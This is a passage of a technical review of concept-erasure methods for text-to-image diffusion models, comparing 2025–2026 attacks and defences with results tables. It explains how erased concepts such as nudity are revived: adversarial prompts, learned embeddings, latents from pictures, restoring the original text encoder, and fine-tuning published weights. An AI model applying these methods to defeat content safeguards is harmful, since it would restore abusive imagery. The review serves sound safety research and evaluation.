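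| Method | Erased artist still recognised | Similar artists still recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |

Methods that erased an artist more thoroughly also did more damage to the styles of other artists. Erasing Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, and erasing Bosch changed those in the style of Altdorfer. The two methods trained against attacks, AdvUnlearn and Receler, did the most damage, so some of their robustness may come from erasing more of the styles related to the named artist.

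The case for wide erasure is that people can ask for a concept without naming it. After Concept Ablation removed Van Gogh, "starry night painting" still produced his painting. Removing an artist's name does little to stop imitations if users can describe the brushwork or name a close follower instead. Narrow methods still respond to many such prompts. In Amara and colleagues' tests on objects, UCE preserved similar concepts well, but synonyms and paraphrases still produced the target 68 percent of the time. Receler reduced that to 20 percent, but recognition of similar objects fell to 65 percent.

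The argument for narrow erasure is that it spares related concepts. Van Gogh was one of several Post-Impressionists, and a request to erase his style shouldn't stop someone from generating a picture in the manner of Cézanne. If a company honours hundreds of requests and each one damages a few related styles, whole schools of art could disappear from the model, although nobody asked for that. Erasing nudity broadly also harms other concepts, and those it disturbs most include "women" and "men".

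How broadly to erase a concept therefore depends on the reason for erasing it. For sexual images of children, a developer should block indirect ways of generating them, even if the model also loses the ability to generate many harmless images. For a living artist, the erasure should cover paraphrases of the artist's name and descriptions that reproduce the artist's work, but preserve the rest of the artist's school as far as possible.

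One way to make this precise is to define the concept by the picture's content instead of the prompt's wording. ESD originally aimed to do this by making a picture less likely the more it resembles the target. Under that rule, a prompt for Post-Impressionism would lose only the pictures that look like Van Gogh's, so the school would change only as much as the model had relied on such pictures to depict it. But someone still has to decide how much resemblance is too much, and people are unsure about this. In ESD's user study, raters scored works by a similar artist not far below the artist's own.

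Even when a developer has chosen which related concepts to erase and which to keep, current methods can't follow that boundary exactly. Amara and colleagues tried erasing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor, but the model still rendered similar styles badly. When they erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the retain set one by one, pictures of those animals improved, but the model gradually started generating cats again.

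## 2025 to 2026: new attacks on hardened models and recovery by further training

AdvUnlearn, a 2024 method that trains the text encoder against attacks, seemed to erase churches almost completely. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that UnlearnDiffAtk, the paper's default attack, brought a church back in only 6 percent of attempts, but Pham and colleagues' search for embeddings succeeded in 36 percent on the same model. RECORD, a new search for ordinary text that revives a concept, appeared in February 2025. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used it to get churches in 57 percent of their pictures in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*.

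The 57 percent comes from a different set-up. Beerens and colleagues attacked AdvUnlearn's published weights, but they allowed longer prompts and used a different classifier to judge the pictures. These conditions didn't make every attack stronger. In their tests, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 1.4 percent of the time and P4D, another older attack, 7.0 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk normally adds a few words to an existing prompt, so it may have done worse than usual here.

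The results for AdvUnlearn's other models were similar, except for nudity:

| Erased concept | 2024 paper: default attack | 2024 paper: embedding search | 2025 study: no attack | 2025 study: RECORD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Church | 6% | 36% | 1.6% | 57.0% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% | 0.2% | 50.0% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% | 0.8% | 33.0% |
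| Nudity | 21% | 39% | 38.4% | 39.2% |

For nudity, RECORD barely raised the rate above the baseline without an attack. That baseline is surprisingly high, perhaps because the classifier had only a few descriptions to choose from and labelled too many pictures as nude.

### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

An attacker is free to use an attack that the defender never tested. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, a model's vulnerability is

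V = max s(a), taken over all possible attacks.

Researchers can only take the maximum success rate over the attacks they have tried, which can't exceed V. A new attack can raise this maximum but not lower it. For the church model it rose from 6 to 36 and then to 57 percent, and a better search may raise it again. An inaccurate classifier can inflate a measured rate, but a low rate never proves that a model is safe. Beerens and colleagues therefore call a model robust only if no prompt can make it generate the concept. Testing can't confirm that a model meets this definition, although one successful prompt is enough to show that it doesn't.

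Yimeng Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with UnlearnDiffAtk partly because it differs from the search in AdvUnlearn's training loop, so it counts as an attack the model has not seen. The test was fair and the model did well, but the result poorly predicted how it would do against the next two attacks.

This is partly because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged. Beerens and colleagues point out that some vectors passed directly to the denoiser are therefore certain to work. That can't explain RECORD's success, because RECORD used text that went through the edited encoder.

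Another reason may be that the inputs that revive a concept are widely spread. Beerens and colleagues searched for such embeddings from many random starting points, some close to the prompt for Van Gogh's style and others far from it. They found a reviving embedding near every region they sampled, and the text RECORD produced also stayed far from the original prompt. A defence that hardens the model around the concept's name would miss such inputs. These findings fit poorly with Yin and colleagues' view that the best training attacks lie close to the centre of a concept's region, but the RECORD study did not include their method, S-GRACE.

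Beerens and colleagues exaggerate when they conclude that attackers can "always" recover the erased concept. Against ScissorHands, RECORD produced garbage trucks 1.0 percent of the time and parachutes 2.0 percent, no more often than prompts without any attack. ScissorHands also severely damages other pictures, so the models that best withstood the new attack were among the least useful.

### When a new attack appears after release

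A company can respond to a new attack by erasing the concept again and replacing the model on its servers. If it has published the weights, it can also release a better version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep it. Erasure in published weights therefore has to withstand attacks invented after release.

Efficiency matters because developers will have to repeat erasure as new attacks appear. Beerens and colleagues mention that the definition of unwanted content can also change, for example when copyright law does, and every new base model needs its own erasures. At about 22 hours per concept, erasing a hundred concepts one after another with AdvUnlearn would take three months on one graphics processor. S-GRACE, at four minutes per concept, would take less than seven hours, and RECE, at 3.4 seconds, less than six minutes. But a fast method can't make up for weak robustness in weights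 that are already public, since repeating the erasure doesn't change existing copies.

### Attackers without the weights

Many of these attacks require the model's weights, which users of a hosted service don't have. RECORD needs the weights of both the original and the edited model, and Beerens and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method.

Weng and colleagues measured how much difference access makes. Their benchmark, M-ErasureBench, compares text with the learned embeddings and noisy latents that attackers can prepare from pictures. To imitate an attacker without access, they prepared the embedding or latent on ordinary Stable Diffusion and then gave it to the edited model. A detector looked for the erased object in the results, averaged here over the ten CIFAR-10 classes:

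| Input | Access to the edited weights | ESD | UCE | Receler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | No | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | No | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Yes | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | No | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Latent from a picture | Yes | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Latent from a picture | No | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

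The latent results use an empty prompt, which gave the highest rates. Unedited Stable Diffusion generated the object 96.1 percent of the time from ordinary prompts.

The objection is partly right. Learned embeddings worked less than half as often without access to the edited weights, and against Receler they worked no better than ordinary prompts. But small random changes to the example pictures raised the rates to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE, still without access to the weights. Hiding the weights did not protect UCE against attacks that used latents.

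A website that accepts only text is safe from both of these attacks because users cannot submit an embedding or a latent. The risk is greater for services that let users personalise the model or edit their own pictures. The risk also depends on whether the attacker has a model similar to the edited one. Stable Diffusion's original weights are public, but if a company has never released a related model, attackers have much less information to use.

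A similar search by Xiang and colleagues worked even on an untrained denoiser, so the latent figures don't show that the edited models still encode the object. The source of the object makes little difference to the operator of an editing service, though, because the service still delivers a picture it was supposed to refuse.

Weng and colleagues offer a remedy called IRECE that needs no training. At one step of the generation, it uses cross-attention maps to find the locations most closely linked to the erased concept. It then replaces the latent z_t in those locations with fresh noise ξ:

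z_new = (1 − M) ⊙ z_t + M ⊙ ξ,

where M is 1 at the marked locations and 0 elsewhere. The edited model then finishes the picture, and the surroundings remain mostly as they were. For latents prepared with full access, IRECE reduced the detection rate from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler, and from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE. These are large reductions, but the object still appeared in at least a third of the pictures.

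### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025) suggests why a model can resist one attack and fail against another. Kevin Lu, Minh Pham and their co-authors describe two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it but may still be able to generate it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still leads the model towards the concept, but the model has become so unlikely to generate the concept that it produces something similar instead.

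The team tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, and generated more than 100,000 pictures. Besides gradient ascent and methods already familiar from 2023 and 2024, they included Task Vector, which first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights W in the opposite direction:

W_new = W − β (W_tuned − W),

where β sets how far to go.

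They ran searches for embeddings and text, as others had, and added tests that give the model a different kind of help. In one, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model completes the picture. In another, the program adds extra noise after every step, so that the generation wanders more widely and may stumble on a concept that the edited model normally avoids. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised unrelated ones:

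| Method | Embedding search | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completing a picture after 5 steps | After 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
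| Task Vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

RECE is the clearest case of a defence that works against one attack but not another. It was almost as resistant to UnlearnDiffAtk as gradient ascent was, but it completed the erased concept in more than a third of the images that the original model had begun. STEREO resisted this second attack when the original model ran the first 5 denoising steps, but not when it ran the first 10. Against both versions of ESD, adding noise was more effective than UnlearnDiffAtk, even though it doesn't search for an adversarial input.

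These tests have weaknesses. After 10 steps, the original model has already settled much of the layout, so the edited model gets a strong hint. The hint isn't sufficient by itself, since gradient ascent completed the concept only 3.2 percent of the time. The noise test used several pictures generated with different amounts of noise and kept the one that best matched the concept, so the extra tries account for some of its success.

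The team also covered part of a picture and had the model fill it in. Task Vector, which had resisted the embedding search, still restored a recognisable *Starry Night*. The classifier recognised the concept more than 60 percent of the time for every method, but this result is of little use because the classifier's input included the uncovered part of the picture. The CLIP score inside the covered area is more informative. It was 29.5 for the original model, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO.

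To find out how each method works, the team tracked what the model drew when prompted with the concept's name as the erasure grew stronger. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the model tended to settle on a consistent substitute, which would be expected if the prompt still led towards the concept and the nearest surviving alternative took its place. Under ESD, it drew more varied pictures, similar to those it draws without a prompt. The team acknowledges that a method that only steers away from the concept can also produce a consistent substitute, and that some methods, including STEREO and Task Vector, fit neither description neatly.

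Destroying a concept can badly damage unrelated ones. The three methods that best resisted the embedding search left unrelated concepts recognisable in 52 to 60 percent of pictures, compared with 70 to 75 percent for the other four. STEREO was designed to limit such damage but did about as much as gradient ascent. The pattern might be different for concepts such as violence, which the team did not study.

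### What remains inside the model

If most methods only steer away from a concept, the denoiser should still contain the mechanism for drawing it. Shi, Wei and colleagues looked for that mechanism with sparse autoencoders in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features respond mainly to one concept.

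Shi and colleagues gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They looked for features that had responded to the cat in the original model but responded less after the erasure. From the original model's values for a few dozen such features, they built a fixed direction d. They then added it to the edited model's activations h while the model drew scenes that they had not used to build it:

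h_new = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. The weights and prompts stayed the same. As a control, they put the same values on randomly chosen features.

They planned to test six erasure methods on 13 concepts, or 78 combinations, and 67 had enough suitable pictures. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random features, and if a statistical test supported the difference. By this standard, 40 of the 67 combinations recovered:

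| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

After UCE had erased cats, for instance, the detector found a cat in 76 percent of pictures made with the chosen features and in none made with random features. This is expected because UCE edits only cross-attention. Only 5 of the 13 concepts came back after erasure with ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention.

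A simpler direction revived the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in cases where the sparse features had failed. This direction is the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the concept. The earlier failures therefore don't show that most styles were gone, because a failed recovery rules out only the direction that the researchers tried.

The successes should also be interpreted with caution. The signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, so it may supply some of the content that returns. The detector also accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. Shi and colleagues call the main experiment exploratory because they reused test scenes while refining the method. They also counted a combination as recovered if either of two versions of the audit succeeded.

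The audit's results were weaker on new pictures generated with the method fixed in advance. For cats erased with UCE, the detector was positive in 7 of 48 pictures (15 percent), compared with none of 48 for the random features, which was too few to count as a recovery under the audit's own rule. The result was stronger when people judged a sample, with 10 of 20 pictures showing a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. For English springers erased from Flux with double projections, the corresponding detector counts were 11 and 8 of 48, hardly a difference. The audit is good evidence that edited versions of Stable Diffusion can still respond to a concept's internal signal, but it can't measure how much of the concept they have kept.

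### Teaching the concept again

People who download a model can also train it further. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this with ESD and UCE models from which they had erased one of the ten Imagenette objects or one of five artistic styles. They compared two kinds of training. One reverses ESD's target, so that the model moves towards the concept instead of away from it. The other is DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching a model a particular subject from a few pictures, which they supplied with pictures of the erased concept. A classifier recognised the objects this often:

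| Method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Each run took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics processor. Erasing a concept with ESD takes more than an hour and a half on a different processor, so undoing the erasure may be much quicker.

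Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had been dormant, but their experiments can't distinguish reviving a concept from teaching it again. DreamBooth trains on pictures of the concept. The reversed training needs no outside pictures, but the paper's notation suggests that the original model provides its target, in which case the concept comes from a model that never lost it. A control experiment would apply the same training to a model that had never learned the concept.

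After DreamBooth training, the ESD models had an average CLIP score of 0.67 for the erased style, three times the original model's 0.22. A model that had only recovered an old ability shouldn't score so much higher than the original. The score for Caravaggio was 0.97, which is implausibly high for CLIP's comparison of an image with text, so the measurements may be faulty.

A developer who wants to publish weights needs to know how much training would bring an erased concept back, whether or not the model had retained it. The amount seems to depend on the concept and on which layers the erasure changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defence against such training, found that golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures, while a style erased with ESD-x withstood about four times as much. The paper attributes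 this to styles being spread over more weights than objects, and to ordinary fine-tuning changing the same weights as ESD-u. In Kevin Lu and colleagues' tests, however, ESD-u had resisted the embedding search better than ESD-x, so the better choice of layers may depend on the kind of attack.

Further training can also restore erased concepts in transformers. In *Concept Score Relearning* (September 2026), Tae, Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the average rate of explicit nudity from 8 to 50 percent in Flux models edited with six erasure methods.

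### Customising a model for something else

Most people fine-tune a downloaded model to make it draw something specific, such as their dog, or adopt a certain look, but this can unintentionally bring an erased concept back. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported such resurgence in models edited with MACE. In one example, a model with cars erased drew one after fine-tuning when prompted only for an airplane. In tests on ten erased celebrities, more training pictures and more training steps both led to more resurgence.

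*Erased but Recoverable*, from November 2026, examines everyday customisation more systematically. Jun Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then customised each model to draw a particular dog, using four pictures of it. They did this with DreamBooth and two other common techniques. These are the results for DreamBooth:

| Method | Guns from ordinary prompts: before | after | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds: before | after |
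| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 30% | 64% | 70% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

This is better evidence than Liu and Zhang's that knowledge survives erasure. A model can't learn what a gun looks like from pictures of a dog, so the guns must have come from the model itself. Among the older methods, ESD and Co-Erasing had erased guns most thoroughly, and they also lost the most of that erasure. UCE, Forget-Me-Not and SPM changed less, but Forget-Me-Not and SPM had left many guns before the further training.

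Small differences in the table mean little. Most figures are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so a rise of 2 points may come from a single picture. Customisation doesn't weaken an erasure in every respect. Another attack, P4D, succeeded against the ESD model 47 percent of the time before DreamBooth and 24 percent afterwards.

### Erasures that survive customisation

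ResAlign, an earlier defence, simulates later fine-tuning during erasure so that the erased model will withstand it. Jun Li and colleagues argue that this may not protect against techniques it hasn't simulated. Their method, SHACE, instead controls where in the model the erasure takes place.

It relies on the fact that an attention layer consists of several heads, which each carry out their own attention calculation. Jun Li and colleagues customised the original model for various unrelated subjects and recorded how much each head's output changed. They looked at the main directions in which the output varies, and measured how well these matched before and after:

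similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r,

where the columns of U₀ and U are the r main directions at the start and later on, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular. With a single direction that has turned by 60 degrees, it is 0.25. They also measured how much the strength of the output changed, |log(m / m₀)|, which treats a doubling and a halving as equally large. A stable head scores well on both measures and fluctuates little during training.

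In models customised after an erasure, the outputs of the stable heads ended up closer to those of the original model than the outputs of other heads did. This suggested that later training would tend to undo any part of the erasure stored in the stable heads. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable cross-attention heads and trains the rest with a target like ESD's, using both prompts and pictures of the concept.

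SHACE kept guns to 6 percent of pictures or less after all three kinds of customisation. Guns appeared in 4 percent of pictures when the subject was a person or a vase instead of a dog. The rate was also 4 percent with two fine-tuning techniques that Jun Li and colleagues had not used to select the heads, compared with 12 and 14 percent for ResAlign. The erasure also lasted when they extended DreamBooth from 200 to 600 steps. General damage to the model didn't cause this persistence, since FID before customisation was 32.1, slightly better than ESD's 32.8.

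Their own comparison of different heads raises doubts about the explanation, however:

| Heads frozen during erasure | Guns from ordinary prompts: before | after DreamBooth | UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds: before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

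Freezing any 30 heads, even the least stable, prevented most of the recovery. If later training mainly undid changes to stable heads, freezing the least stable ones should have helped much less. Choosing stable heads mostly made the model harder to attack before customisation, and that advantage remained afterwards. SHACE clearly works better than the alternatives in this test, but perhaps not for the reason given in its paper.

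Jun Li and colleagues don't claim that SHACE can stop someone who trains the model on pictures of guns, and describe this as an unsolved problem for every method that edits weights. Even complete removal might not solve it, since Ren and colleagues' generator readily learned painters' styles although it had been trained on almost no art. An erasure can at best make relearning slower and more expensive for a determined user who has both the weights and the pictures.

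## 2025 to 2026: attempts to be fast, robust and precise at once

By 2025, some methods met one or two of the three demands well. UCE erases a concept in seconds, STEREO withstands many attacks, and SPEED barely changes images of celebrities other than those erased. Several methods from 2026 aim to meet all three demands, and some come much closer than earlier methods. But they were tested against different attacks, so the attacks missing from each evaluation matter as much as the scores.

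### TEA: five seconds of training on the text encoder

Text Encoder Alignment (*TEA*; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged, as AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE do. It trains the encoder to make the encodings of forbidden prompts indistinguishable from those of harmless ones, and needs no search for attacks.

To erase nudity, a language model writes 50 prompts that mention it and five harmless counterparts for each, which makes 250 pairs. "Topless woman in garden", for instance, goes with "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small second network, the discriminator, looks at the encoding h of one token at a time and estimates the probability D(h) that it came from a forbidden prompt. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the encoder to fool it. The encoder minimises

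0.5 × mean of −ln(1 − D(h)) + 1.0 × mean of (1 − cos(a, a\*)).

The first mean covers the tokens of the forbidden prompts. A token contributes 2.30 if the discriminator assigns it to a forbidden prompt with probability 0.9, but only 0.69 if that probability is 0.5. The second mean covers the tokens of the harmless prompts, where a is a token's current encoding and a\* its original one. This second term keeps "woman in floral summer dress" close to its original encoding while "topless woman" moves.

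The encoder being trained also encodes the harmless prompts. When Farashah and colleagues instead compared the forbidden prompts with the original encoder's fixed encodings of the harmless ones, the discriminator soon became so accurate that the encoder learned little from it.

They justify the approach with a bound. The denoiser receives nothing of the prompt except its encoding, so it can't draw nudity more often for one group of prompts than for another if the groups' encodings are identical. More generally,

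P(nudity | forbidden prompts) ≤ P(nudity | harmless prompts) + g,

where g is the largest gap that any test, from a sufficiently broad class, can find between the two groups of encodings. Suppose harmless prompts lead to nudity 1 percent of the time, and the best test responds to 12 percent of the forbidden encodings and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Then g is 7 percent, and forbidden prompts can lead to nudity at most 8 percent of the time.

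The bound limits an average over prompts from a given distribution, so it doesn't rule out attacks that use the worst prompt or one outside that distribution. The discriminator is also a two-layer network that takes single tokens as input, so it may miss differences that the denoiser can use. In a separate test, the alignment worked to some extent. After training, a linear classifier separated the two groups less accurately at every layer of the encoder, while it still separated forbidden prompts from ordinary COCO captions almost perfectly.

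TEA aligns every token in a prompt because the encoder spreads the meaning of "nude" to the surrounding words. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that express the concept, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, rose from 1.2 to 28.3 percent.

Training is short because it takes only about 16 updates (two passes through 250 pairs in batches of 32), compared with ESD's 1,000, and each update runs only the encoder and the discriminator. The five seconds presumably exclude the time the language model takes to write the prompts, but a developer can reuse the same prompts for every model.

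These are the main results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the average over MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, all used here as ready-made prompts by an attacker without access to the edited model:

| Method | Training time | Time per picture | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 1× | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| SAFREE | none | 1.5× | 55.58% | 11.00 | 31.15 |
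| UCE | 2 s | 1× | 43.36% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | 0.7 h | 1× | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| GLoCE | 120 s | 1.2× | 3.10% | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15 h | 1× | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 90 s | 1× | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 5 s | 1× | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

TEA is more robust than AdvUnlearn and DES, a 2025 method that also trains the text encoder, but only by a few images. Its main advantage is that it reaches similar robustness about 10,000 times faster than AdvUnlearn and loses less than a third as much CLIP score. Farashah and colleagues also ran attacks with full access to the edited models, including UnlearnDiffAtk, and these again succeeded least often against TEA. On the ordinary prompts of I2P, TEA removed more than 99 percent of the exposed body parts. Although its training prompts mostly describe women, it removed male and female nudity about equally well, with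 a much smaller gap between the two than RECE.

### What TEA's tests leave out

All of these attacks use text. Farashah and colleagues report no tests with learned embeddings, which recovered concepts from AdvUnlearn after text attacks had mostly failed, or with latents prepared from a picture. They explicitly exclude attacks that train the model further. TEA leaves the denoiser unchanged, so an attacker with the weights can simply put the original encoder back to restore the concept, as with AdvUnlearn. The five-second edit therefore suits a hosted service much better than a published model.

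The side effects of erasing nudity have been measured only on COCO captions, which are a poor test of vulnerable concepts such as "women". Many of TEA's harmless prompts describe clothed women, so its second loss term probably helps preserve the model's ability to generate them, but counting recognisable women in images generated before and after the edit would be better evidence.

After TEA erased ten celebrities, a detector recognised them in less than 1 percent of pictures. It recognised 100 other people in 82.6 percent, down from 89.8 percent. SPEED kept recognition of other people at 89.1 percent in its own test of ten erasures. At least 96.8 percent of TEA's pictures for the erased names still contained a face, so TEA removed the identity without removing the person. For ESD, the share was between 66 and 74 percent, so some of its apparent success came from pictures with no face to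 recognise.

TEA caused more unintended changes when it erased artists' styles. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical ones. After TEA erased Van Gogh, pictures in his style differed from the original model's by 0.40 and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.18. The figures for UCE were 0.25 and 0.05. When Kelly McKernan was the target, pictures in other artists' styles changed by 0.22 with TEA and 0.03 with UCE. TEA removes a style more strongly than UCE, but it is far from precise.

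It also has a setting that trades robustness against precision. Doubling the weight on harmless prompts raised the CLIP score from 30.65 to 30.97 and attack success from 1.1 to 5.0 percent. Halving that weight and doubling the other lowered attack success to 0.4 percent and the CLIP score to 30.01. This trade-off is smaller than AdvUnlearn's.

### HiRM: changing the first layers, judging by the last

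A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of blocks. Earlier work had traced visual attributes such as style to the first block, and Diff-QuickFix, a 2023 method, edits only a matrix there. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that Diff-QuickFix worked badly for nudity. It reduced nudity on a subset of I2P from 24.8 to 7.1 percent but lowered the CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.273. Pushing the first block's output for nudity towards random vectors cut nudity to 0.75 percent but ruined the model, with a CLIP score of 0.187. The first block seems to hold basic features that many concepts share, which later blocks combine into specific meanings.

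Their method, HiRM, therefore trains the first block but measures the error at the end of the encoder. It minimises

(1/T) Σ ‖h_t − s_t‖²,

where h_t is the final encoding of token t in a prompt for the target, s_t is the encoding it should have, and T is the number of tokens. In one version, s_t is a random vector. In the other, called HiRM-S, it comes from an anchor, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so HiRM-S constructs one. It takes the encodings of prompts with and without nudity, such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtracts the difference from the encoding of the forbidden prompt.

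HiRM-S trains on a single prompt with no retain set, making 15 passes to erase an object, 25 for nudity and 30 for a style. It needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16.3 for ESD, so it runs on modest hardware.

On the object task of UnlearnCanvas, HiRM-S removed 96 percent of the targets and left 98 percent of the other objects recognisable, while ESD left 56 percent recognisable. For styles, HiRM-S removed 96 percent of the targets and left 93 percent of the others recognisable.

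Lee and colleagues also ran two probes from *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, completion after five steps and added noise, and took the figures for the older methods from that paper:

| Method | Concept recovered by completion | Recovered with added noise | Unrelated concepts recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
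| HiRM-S | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

STEREO resists both probes better, but it loses almost half of the unrelated concepts. HiRM-S is a few points less robust and keeps four fifths of those concepts, which no other method in the comparison does. This is the best evidence so far that a model can resist such probes without severely damaging its other abilities.

HiRM does not change the denoiser, which can still draw a parachute as well as before. The low rates mean that HiRM's encoding of "parachute" doesn't help the denoiser enough to finish one, not that the concept is gone. Anyone who supplies the original encoding instead will get a parachute.

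HiRM-S resisted text attacks on nudity well, though it was not the best method. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 19 percent of the time and MMA-Diffusion 3 percent. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept, held UnlearnDiffAtk to 10 percent but lowered image quality more. Ring-A-Bell almost never succeeded against HiRM-S, and the version with random vectors resisted it equally well. The resistance therefore does not seem to depend on HiRM-S subtracting the same kind of difference vector that Ring-A-Bell uses to build its prompts.

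HiRM performs poorly when erasing several targets at once. Lee and colleagues trained separate edits for six styles and averaged them. The combined model removed 88 percent of the targets, but recognition of other styles fell to 66 percent.

### AEGIS: a different target and a restrained update

An edit to the denoiser is harder to undo than an edit to the encoder, because replacing the denoiser means replacing the model itself. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) returns to editing the denoiser with ESD's training target, but changes what the target pushes the model away from.

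They first observe that a single word represents a concept poorly. After ESD had erased "nudity", the model's noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had changed a lot, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" had hardly changed. They suspect that these words form a cluster with "nudity" towards its edge, and that attacks succeed by finding inputs closer to the middle.

AEGIS keeps ESD's formula but replaces the name c with a learned embedding c′:

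target = ε\*(z_t, ∅) − η [ε\*(z_t, c′) − ε\*(z_t, ∅)].

To find c′, the program takes small steps that reduce the sum

‖ε\*(z_t, c′) − ε(z_t, c)‖² + ‖ε\*(z_t, c′) − ε\*(z_t, c)‖².

As before, ε\* is the original model and ε the edited one. The sum is smallest when the original model's prediction for c′ is halfway between the two models' predictions for the concept's name. c′ changes as training changes the edited model. Like AdvUnlearn, AEGIS also learns an attack embedding and trains the edited model on it instead of on the name alone. Each search takes one step per training iteration.

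Fengpeng Li and colleagues believe that c′ approximates the centre of the concept, but their support for this is indirect, and the formula doesn't include "erotic" or any other related word. Still, replacing the name with c′ in plain ESD reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76 to 26 percent and the share of nude pictures without an attack from 20 to 6 percent.

The other half of AEGIS protects the rest of the model without a retain set. Since no short list of prompts covers everything the model can draw, AEGIS instead penalises distance from the original weights θ\*, with the loss ½‖θ − θ\*‖². The gradient of this loss is g_r = θ − θ\*, the route the weights have travelled so far. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss. If the next erasure step wouldn't carry the weights further along that route, AEGIS leaves it alone. Otherwise it uses

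g = g_e − ω (⟨g_e, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

where ω rises from 0 towards 1 during training.

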